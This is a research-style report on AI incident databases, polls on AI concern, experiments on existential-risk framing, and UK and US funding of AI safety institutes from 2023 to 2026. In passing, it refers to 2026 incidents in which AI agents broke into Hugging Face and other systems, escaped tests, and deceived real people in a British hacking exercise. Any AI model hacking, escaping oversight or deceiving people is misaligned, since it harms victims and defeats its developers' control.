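The number of submissions to FAccT is an imperfect measure of bias research. The conference has widened its range of topics, so some of the growth may be unrelated to bias. Its organisers also reported that reviewers suspected some authors had used AI to write without disclosing it, which could increase the number of papers without any increase in research. The count could also miss bias research if scientists who fear losing a grant describe it as work on "reliability" or "evaluation".

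The main reason for caution is timing, since many of the papers submitted in January 2026 will have come from work begun before the terminations. A grant cancelled in 2025 might otherwise have supported a doctoral student until 2028. Money from other sources also continued. In Shrestha and colleagues' sample, American researchers were first authors of just under half the papers, so most were led from countries where NSF's decisions have little direct effect. Google had the largest share of authorship of any institution in research on general fairness methods, although universities more often led the work. If the cuts did lasting harm, it should appear first among American university authors, probably from 2027 onwards, and their share could decline even while the worldwide total kept rising.

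## Which incidents get noticed: databases, polls and experiments

Kevin Whiteacre's 2006 study and ProPublica's 2016 report described similar racial disparities in risk scores, but only ProPublica's drew a national response. To find out which AI failures get attention, researchers have studied incident databases, pollsters have asked people how worried they are, and political scientists have shown people headlines and measured the effect. None of these methods tracks research funding. Databases cover only reported incidents and polls cover only stated concerns, so linking either to funding would require evidence from research budgets.

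### Which recorded incidents draw a response

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news stories and other documents about AI failures, modelled on the databases that help the aviation industry learn from crashes. Contributors submit articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held on 10 March 2025.

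They sorted the incidents by whether the database named a developer, who made the system, and a deployer, who put it into use, and whether the two were the same. To study responses, they used a tag that the database's editors began adding to reports in 2023. A report was supposed to get the tag if it contained a public, official acknowledgement from a person or organisation allegedly responsible for the incident. The editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but only five of the reports met that definition. The others contained remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from a company, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators who were not responsible. The tag is therefore a poor measure of how companies account for their failures, though it roughly indicates which incidents made other people act.

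Incidents in which nobody knew who had made or used the system were the most likely to have a tagged response. They made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with responses. About 14 of these 90 incidents, or 15 per cent, had a response, compared with 5 per cent of the whole database and just under 4 per cent of incidents where one organisation both developed and deployed the system.

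Four-fifths of these anonymous cases involved deepfakes, AI-generated images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. In the best-documented case, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among students in 2023. The police never recovered an image. Parents organised, a 14-year-old and her mother lobbied in Washington, state legislators promised a law, and a Democrat and a Republican reintroduced a bill in the House of Representatives. Editors tagged 21 reports about the case as responses.

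Richards and colleagues suggest that people pushed for new laws because they had nobody to sue or complain to. This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Most deepfake incidents date from 2023 or later, after the editors had started tagging, so older kinds of failure were less likely to get a tag. Sexual images of schoolchildren would cause outrage even if everyone knew who had made them. 14 incidents are too few to separate these influences.

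The victim's status also seemed to matter. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, a company vice-president published a blog post, but when another Microsoft system harmed an organisation, the company opened an official inquiry within a month. Repetition also affected the response. Press coverage of crashes involving driver-assistance systems usually blames the driver, but journalists blamed Tesla after its cars had hit a third parked emergency vehicle. Harm by public bodies drew almost no response, and one report about the Detroit police, who had made three false arrests after using facial recognition, accounted for nearly all of it.

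The reaction to deepfakes focused on punishing the people who made them. Richards and colleagues point out that the debate largely ignored social media companies, whose services let people share the images without revealing where they came from. As Stone's work on blame would suggest, people can pay a great deal of attention to a problem and still overlook part of its cause.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

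All of these comparisons start with incidents that had already reached the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to get there. In its examples, a fatal driverless-car collision is likely to pass, while a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language is likely to fail. The table follows both through the filters, with some details added for illustration.

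| Filter | Fatal driverless-car crash in the US | Credit model that penalises certain postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can see the harm | Witnesses see it at once | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | The car had no driver | Applicants may blame their income or the bank's staff |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Police, regulator and company all keep files | The lender has thousands of separate decisions and no record of a pattern |
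| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The regulator investigates and journalists follow | No applicant can afford to sue, and the lender has no reason to publish |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | Contributors read about it in English | There is no article, or only one in a language few contributors read |
| Scope: the report fits the definition | A death clearly counts | The harm may count, but there is no single event to enter |

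In Mengesha and colleagues' version, the lender eventually replaces the credit model without anyone having named the problem.

Small disadvantages at each filter produce a large one overall, because the chances multiply. Suppose the crash has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six filters and the credit harm has a 50 per cent chance. The crash then has a 53 per cent chance of reaching the database and the credit harm 1.6 per cent. If both kinds of harm were equally common, the database would contain 34 crashes for every credit case. A funder who set priorities by counting entries would conclude that unfair lending hardly ever happens.

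Even dramatic events can go unnoticed. If Anthropic and OpenAI had not reviewed old runs, some of the 2026 break-ins might never have become public, in which case no database could have recorded them.

Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's monitor, which had 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, uses software to group news stories that appear within four days of each other. A lawsuit months after the event can therefore show up as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so most of the apparent tenfold increase was extra coverage.

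### What a rising count means

A count of incidents can rise because people report more of them, because more people use the technology, or because each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60 per cent to about a third.

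Those estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59 per cent chance that exposure had grown while the risk per conversation fell. Still, the cause of an increase matters for research funding. Research into a new model might be sensible if that model had become more dangerous, but crisis services and limits on access might do more good if the same risk had reached three times as many people.

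Public health agencies have long had to act on incomplete counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow the agencies' practice of assigning an outbreak to a phase instead of waiting for a precise number. They propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
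2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the technology, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: cases settle at a high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: cases are few and minor because the controls work.

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to guide policy. A government might only watch for rare incidents but investigate a type that is expanding quickly.

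Abraham and colleagues tested whether the AI Incident Database could be used to identify the right phase. They chose driverless cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The phases inferred from each count agreed in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. For driverless cars, press reports were nearly useless as a guide to how often collisions happened.

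Incident counts are more informative about attention. After fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, the database's count rose sharply, then returned to its usual level within 6 to 12 months. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents, by contrast, rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data, after allowing for media interest and the popularity of deepfake software. They attribute the difference to who controls the technology. Uber could suspend its tests immediately, but nobody can recall software that anonymous users have already copied. Deepfakes may therefore generate more demands for legislation, as Richards and colleagues found, while leaving governments with fewer ways to act.

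Abraham and colleagues also warn policymakers about media-driven distortion and recommend tools to flag "viral but low-severity cases". Cases go viral partly because people can easily repeat them. In *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, Shaffer Shane (2023) describes a Twitter user who in September 2020 posted long images with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other. Twitter's software for cropping image previews picked McConnell each time. Other users copied the test, some with characters from *The Simpsons*, and newspapers could print a screenshot that needed little explanation. Twitter soon gave up automatic cropping. A single picture can't show the damage from the lender's postcode model, though that damage may be far greater.

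But a viral case that does little direct harm can reveal a serious fault. The cropping test pointed to a racial bias that mattered beyond previews, and the British hacking exercise of July 2026 did no known damage but showed agents deceiving real people. Abraham and colleagues themselves observe that less severe incidents may precede serious ones. A flag for minor cases would be useful as a prompt for officials to check what a case reveals before reacting to its popularity, but harmful if they used it to discard near misses.

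The news media can also amplify the databases' own publications. Early in 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported the claim under a headline that called the post a study.

### Opinion before and after July 2026

Pollsters can tell whether an incident changed public opinion only if they ask the same question, of the same kind of sample, before and after it. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 per cent said they were more concerned. The figure was 52 per cent in August 2023, 51 per cent a year later and 50 per cent in June 2025. Of the 14-point increase by August 2023, 12 points remained 22 months later, a retained share of about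 0.86. No single event explains the increase, but concern faded more slowly than one might expect from Downs's issue-attention cycle.

A similar comparison for the incidents of 2026 would need one poll shortly before Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, another soon after it, and several more in the following months. The year's best-known polls don't allow this comparison. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters felt the same. Voters are not a cross-section of all adults, and neither result is about agents breaking into computers, so the two polls cannot show whether fear of AI rose in July or how long any rise lasted. The Gallup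 poll does show that opposition to data centres was already widespread two months before the disclosures.

### The exit poll of November 2026

The most quoted figure on AI and the American midterm elections comes from an NBC exit poll. It found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said voters appeared to have given legislators a mandate to address AI policy. But the libertarian magazine Reason saw the election as a vote about data centres themselves, as its headline, *It was a data center election after all* (2026), indicates.

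The poll cannot settle this because one question covered both AI and data centres. Suppose people said yes if either subject mattered to them. The 56 per cent could then include 46 per cent who cared only about data centres, 4 per cent who cared only about AI and 6 per cent who cared about both, so AI would have been a major factor for 10 per cent of voters. But it could also include 10 per cent who cared only about data centres, 26 per cent only about AI and 20 per cent about both, which would put AI at 46 per cent. AI is also a broad subject, so someone worried about losing a job to it would count the same as someone worried about agents that escape their developer's control.

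Other results from the election favour Reason's interpretation. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, of which voters rejected only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Critics complained about electricity bills and how few jobs the centres create. These votes don't measure concern about AI safety, because no ballot offered a similar choice about testing models or funding research.

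It is also unclear how much the issue mattered compared with others. Each of the 56 per cent could have had several major factors in mind. Before the election, a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favourable to AI, but this means little without knowing what proportion of the Republicans who won had similar records.

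Crowell & Moring's briefing cites the poll and then lists bills on data centres' energy use, the safety of advanced models, hacking by AI agents and worker retraining. A sponsor of any of these bills could claim the support of 56 per cent of voters. To separate the subjects, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample about data centres and the other half about the safety of AI systems.

### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

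Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, used experiments to test a common complaint about AI safety, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. If that were true, an incident that made catastrophe seem more plausible could weaken support for bias research.

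*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

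As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

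The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After the same adjustment, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment measured perceived impact again with a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11, which was not significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate, calculated from the published figures, runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so it excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. The experiments differed, however, in that British participants in the second each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while American participants in the third rated all the statements.

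Participants worried more about immediate harms than existential ones throughout. In the third experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later test of messages with 1,063 respondents, also suggests that public concern rises more when people hear about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than when they hear about extinction. It was designed to help campaigners mobilise the public, so it is better evidence of which messages work than of whether one concern displaces another.

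The break-ins of 2026 share features with both categories. They were real events with identifiable victims, like the immediate harms in these experiments, and they involved systems acting outside human control, which is central to the existential argument. No experiment in 2024 could have included them in its headlines. They might make the more distant danger easier to believe, or people might see them as ordinary computer crime. A new experiment could describe the Hugging Face intrusion to some participants as a loss of control and to others as a security failure, and compare which research each group wanted to fund.

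Even a firm result about the public would not show what happens to budgets. A survey respondent can become more worried about extinction and bias at once, whereas a research council with a fixed budget can give more to one only by giving less to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction in its review of the debate and treats the effect on funding and institutional agendas as an open question. It sets Hoes and Gilardi's result beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A more direct test would be to have officials at funding agencies divide a fixed sum between proposals after reading different accounts of the same incident, although they might choose differently with real money.

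## Public spending on AI safety in Britain and the United States, 2023 to 2026

On 24 October 2026, 100 days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the British government promised AISI another £120 million. Two weeks later CAISI, its American counterpart, still had $10 million a year, the same as in fiscal 2024. Politicians in both countries had cited the same incidents, so the difference in funding helps show how governments respond to public AI failures. The comparison is rough because Britain had been spending more since 2023 and the two countries set their budgets at different times of year.

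### Britain before the incidents

Britain made its first large commitment in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of model behind the chatbot. That November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The next large commitment came in June 2025, when the Treasury set departmental budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for AISI, out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

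The £240 million was a small cut in AISI's annual funding. That October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time, published yearly amounts of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a fall of 9 per cent (DSIT, 2025). If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy only what £55 million bought in 2025/26. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was meant "to maintain current operations". Some of the other spending announced that day covered three years, and anyone who assumed the same of the £240 million would get £80 million a year and mistake the cut for a rise of a fifth.

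AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by early 2026, when 60 projects received grants. The average grant was therefore at most £450,000, enough for a small team but not for a new laboratory. The money comes from AISI, companies, charities and other governments, so adding the £27 million to AISI's budget would count AISI's contribution twice.

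The table sets out the British decisions in order. The first three came before the disclosures of July 2026.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Taskforce that became AISI | £100m | Initial funding |
| June 2025 | AISI | £240m | £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Early 2026 | Alignment Project | £27m | Whole fund, including money from outside government |
| 24 October 2026 | AISI | £120m | Additional; Treasury announcement gives no period |
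| 24 October 2026 | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Part of a £165m biosecurity initiative |
| 28 October 2026 | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | To respond to incidents involving AI agents |

### What the October package added

The chancellor, John Healey, announced the new money for AISI as part of a wider set of measures four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million as "additional" and says it will pay for testing, research and technical standards. It does not say how many years the money covers, although it gives a three-year period for £23 million promised to a separate institute on the economics of AI.

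AISI's annual budget depends heavily on the unstated period over which it will spend the £120 million. If it spends the money in one year, its budget for that year will triple, from £60 million to £180 million. Spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget to £100 million, and over four years to £90 million. As long as AISI spends all of it by March 2030, when DSIT's plan ends, its total funding for the four years will rise by half, from £240 million to £360 million, however the Treasury divides it.

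Whether that is a rise of half also depends on the starting point. An average of £90 million a year is 50 per cent more than the £60 million that DSIT had planned, but 36 per cent more than the £66 million that AISI had in 2025/26, because £24 million of the new money only makes up for the planned cut. The choice of starting point will also affect later estimates of how much of the increase lasts. If AISI's budget averaged £90 million and then fell back to £66 million, the share of the increase that lasted would be 0.2 measured from the plan and zero measured from 2025/26.

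These sums assume that DSIT's plan was still in force when Healey added to it. DSIT had described its figures as a guide, and AISI had since moved to the Cabinet Office, so the government could have already changed the budget. An American comparison from November 2026, discussed below, is consistent with a British budget of still about £60 million a year. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) also gives some support for treating the money as new, since it calls the AI security funding new but says the same Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology. However, techUK is a trade association that had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and it welcomed the money.

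AISI received less than biosecurity did. The £165 million biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Another £130 million will pay for cyber defence, with £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Budget then added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

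If the £40 million is separate from the rest, the security measures total £455 million. Biosecurity accounts for 36 per cent of that, cyber defence for 29 per cent, AISI for 26 per cent and the new unit for 9 per cent. Only the unit's stated purpose closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. Its job is to deal with incidents, which may involve little research into why agents cause them. AISI does such research, but the Treasury did not say how much of the £120 million would go to it.

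### How much of the British increase the incidents explain

In October 2025, before the incidents, DSIT planned to hold AISI's funding flat until 2030. A year later, the government raised it by half in the Budget. Something in that year probably changed ministers' minds, but the summer's incidents are only one possible cause.

One earlier shock was Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to hold back a model called Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, cited Mythos in a speech and said the government was already "laying the groundwork" for the shield. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore cannot have inspired the Cyber Shield, though they may have helped it get £60 million. Kingdon's theory would predict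 this, since the proposal was ready before the policy window opened.

The PHP flaws that took websites offline on 22 October are a weaker explanation for the funding. They were alarming, and Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* reported that 32 British government services had been offline. But the Treasury published its package within two days, with partners for the laboratory and a promise of support from two AI companies, and officials could hardly have arranged all that so quickly. The flaws may have affected how ministers presented the money, but probably not the amount.

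Ministers linked their wider response to the summer's incidents. In an October speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a cyber attack like the Australian Medicare breach, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He also promised to make the country better prepared for serious incidents involving autonomous systems. The incidents are therefore a plausible reason for some of the £120 million and a very likely reason for the £40 million unit.

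Funding also came faster than legal duties. ITPro quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objecting that the minister's announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Within weeks, the Treasury had given figures for AISI's funding increase and for the new unit.

### What Congress proposed and what it paid

CAISI's budget was $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The executive branch created the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency of the Commerce Department. Congress had never passed a law authorising the centre, but it funded the centre through appropriations, which can pay for a body that has no law of its own.

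The statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to" $10 million was for its centre, CAISI. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026), President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026. This was almost six months before Hugging Face's disclosure. For fiscal 2025, Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills and had funded agencies through a year-long continuing resolution, which broadly carries on existing spending, so CAISI's flat budget that year is weak evidence of what Congress thought of it.

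Jay Obernolte's proposals for a much larger budget also predate the disclosure. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027 to 2029. The nearly 270-page draft also covered many other subjects and was open for comment before its formal introduction.

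Obernolte's narrower bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. At that meeting, Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives two reasons for the withdrawal: Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill's later progress.

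Obernolte cited the Hugging Face attack as a new reason to give CAISI the amount he had requested twice in June. At a hearing on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, he said that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" but did not offer any.

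| Date | Measure | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | Annual funding | $10m a year | Appropriated |
| 23 January 2026 | Fiscal 2026 spending law | Up to $10m | Appropriated |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | $100m a year, 2027–2029 | Draft authorisation |
| 25 June 2026 | H.R. 9363 | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Authorisation approved in committee |
| 25 June 2026 | Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100m a year | Withdrawn |

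In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before 3 January 2027, when a new Congress with a Democratic majority in the House would meet. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* describes the same amount and years in the draft of 4 June, so the funding clause predates the incidents, although the renewed effort to pass the bill came after them.

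None of these authorisations would provide money by itself. CAISI's funding depends on the spending bill for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's April draft included $1.3 billion for all of NIST, more than a quarter below the roughly $1.8 billion that MeriTalk reported for fiscal 2026. A larger share for CAISI would therefore have had to come out of a smaller total.

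The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft text for members to amend and vote on 12 November, nearly four months after the disclosure. The title page was still dated June 2026, so some of the wording may be older than the incidents. The introduction to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NIST and two other agencies, alongside quantum information science and climate research, as a way "to enhance American competitiveness". Both chambers would still have to agree on a bill, and the president would have to sign it, before any increase could reach CAISI.

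### Five billion dollars for AI in science

At the hearing where Obernolte asked for $100 million, Kratsios told the committee that the government would spend $5 billion on the use of AI in scientific research. That is 500 times CAISI's annual budget. Even if spread over ten years, it would be 50 times that budget each year.

The $5 billion is for using AI in scientific research, not for AI safety, and it may not increase total research spending. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding falls in 2027. The pledge also funds the Genesis Mission, which the White House had announced the previous November without a budget. The pledge was announced the day after OpenAI's admission, so it is very unlikely to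 have been a reaction to it.

The pledge shows that tight budgets were not the whole reason for CAISI's flat funding. An administration that can direct $5 billion of existing agency money to AI in science could presumably find another $10 million for testing, 0.2 per cent of that sum. The pledge might also reduce funding for other work. NSF, which pays for university research on AI safety and bias, would have to cut other programmes if its part of the $5 billion had to come from a shrinking budget. Kovac does not say which programmes would lose money.

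### How far apart the two budgets are

The gap between AISI and CAISI looks different depending on the year and on which American figure one uses. The Associated Press, in a report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. The report does not show its working, but the sum is easy to reconstruct. Hürriyet Daily News converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate AISI's planned £60 million is about $80 million. Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

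| AISI | American figure | AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| £60m, planned for 2026/27 | $10m for CAISI | 8 |
| £66m, budget for 2025/26 | $10m for CAISI | 9 |
| £90m, if the October money covers four years | $10m for CAISI | 12 |
| £60m, planned for 2026/27 | $55m for AI at NIST | 1.5 |
| £90m, if the October money covers four years | $100m proposed for CAISI | 1.2 |

It would be a mistake to treat the £240 million as a single year's budget, which would give a multiple of 32. The comparison with NIST's $55 million is defensible for someone interested in all of the agency's AI research, but much of that work is measurement science rather than safety testing. The last row compares money Britain has announced with money Congress has not authorised, so the comparison is hypothetical.

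The best figure for the ratio between the two bodies' ordinary budgets in 2026 is eight to one, and twelve to one is a reasonable estimate of what may follow if Congress does nothing. Neither ratio covers all of the two countries' spending on AI safety. British research councils and the NSF also fund university work on AI safety from their general budgets, and American defence and intelligence agencies can test models without CAISI.

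### Why the two governments responded differently

The budget calendar explains part of the contrast. Britain had a Budget on 28 October, 104 days after the first disclosure, and the chancellor could put money in it without waiting for a separate authorisation. Congress had passed the fiscal 2026 bill that covers CAISI in January and was still working on the 2027 bill in November, so the lack of change in CAISI's budget by then is weak evidence that Congress didn't want to change it. But Congress can pass emergency spending at any time, as it did during the pandemic, and its failure to do so here suggests that legislators did not see CAISI's funding as an emergency. If the calendar was the main obstacle, CAISI's budget should rise substantially in the final law for fiscal 2027, rather than end up near $10 million.

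Britain also had more capacity to spend new money. AISI could spend another £120 million through existing teams and grant programmes, whereas $100 million would have made CAISI ten times its size. Kratsios told the July hearing that the government struggles to hire people who can test advanced models, because they earn much more in industry. H.R. 9363 capped the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI could hire, and Obernolte tried to remove the cap before withdrawing that amendment too. These problems could justify expanding CAISI slowly, but they don't justify no increase at all. The British taskforce received £100 million in 2023, when it barely existed.

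Party politics explains less than one might expect. Republicans and Democrats on the science committee voted together for H.R. 9363, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million. Support also crossed party lines in Britain, where a Conservative government created the institute and Labour chancellors funded it in 2025 and 2026.

In the United States, the difficulty is more that the money is tied to other measures. The Great American AI Act combines the $100 million with clauses that would stop states from passing certain AI laws. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, oppose those clauses, MeriTalk reported in June. A legislator who wants CAISI to have more money may therefore vote against the bill because of those clauses. The two House bills will lapse if Congress does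 not pass them before its term ends in January. In Britain, AISI received its extra money without a dispute of this kind.

Britain may have had a stronger reason to spend because most of the leading developers are American. Narayan complained that much of the technology on which Britain depends is "being developed outside this country". The British government has limited control over these companies, but it can acquire expertise that makes them willing to share models. Even with that expertise, access is uncertain. In September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models ahead of testing in the United States, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, and British officials had to negotiate with the White House to keep AISI's access.

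The public record gives little support, at least in OpenAI's case, to the claim that American companies used their influence to keep CAISI small. The Associated Press reports that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A company may prefer a well-funded federal tester to 50 state regulators, or may want a government body to vouch for its products.

Location and capacity can explain why Britain spent more to begin with, but not why it changed its plan. In October 2025, Britain already depended on foreign models and AISI was already the larger institute, yet DSIT planned a flat budget for it. An explanation of the change has to draw on what was new in 2026, including Mythos, the summer's incidents and a new chancellor preparing his first Budget.

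The two countries also experienced somewhat different events. Britain had its own incident in July, when agents in AISI's hacking exercise targeted real people, and its ministers were watching another government deal with the Medicare breach. The companies responsible and the best-known victim, Hugging Face, were based in the United States. Comparing only two countries with this many differences cannot isolate the effect of the incidents. It does show that a well-publicised AI incident does not automatically bring money for safety research within a few months.

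### Money from companies and private funders

The clearest private contribution after July is in the British package. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the summer's incidents, offered the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The "£300m" in the headline of Paul's report for LBC, the British radio station, combines these credits with the government's £100 million. The government's money can pay for staff and equipment, but the credits can buy only the use of the two companies' products, which may cost the companies much less to provide than the listed price. The £200 million is also a maximum. Since the laboratory will work on biological threats, the credits do little for research on why AI agents break out of tests.

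The timing of private grants can also mislead. In June 2026, a month before the public heard of the Hugging Face attack, funders set up a $10 million fund for research on multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Because the attack involved hundreds of cooperating agents, the fund's grants will look like a response to it when they appear, even though the funders had already chosen the subject.

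## Official wording and the research that AI safety institutes do

The budgets of AISI and CAISI don't show which research problems the money goes to. Both governments set those out in strategies, remits and announcements, which they rewrote in 2025, more than a year before the public heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The new wording may reflect new research or just relabel old work, and telling which requires looking at what the institutes went on to fund and publish.

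### How American officials described AI before 2021

American officials were presenting AI as a source of national advantage before either institute existed. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had selected as its key strategic documents on AI. They ran to about 2,300 pages, and he labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and themes they mentioned. He classed labels about matters such as economic growth, military strength or technical progress as "traditional", and labels about social and ethical aims as "transformative". He classed safety, privacy and trust as "hybrid" because officials often valued them as ways to get people to adopt AI.

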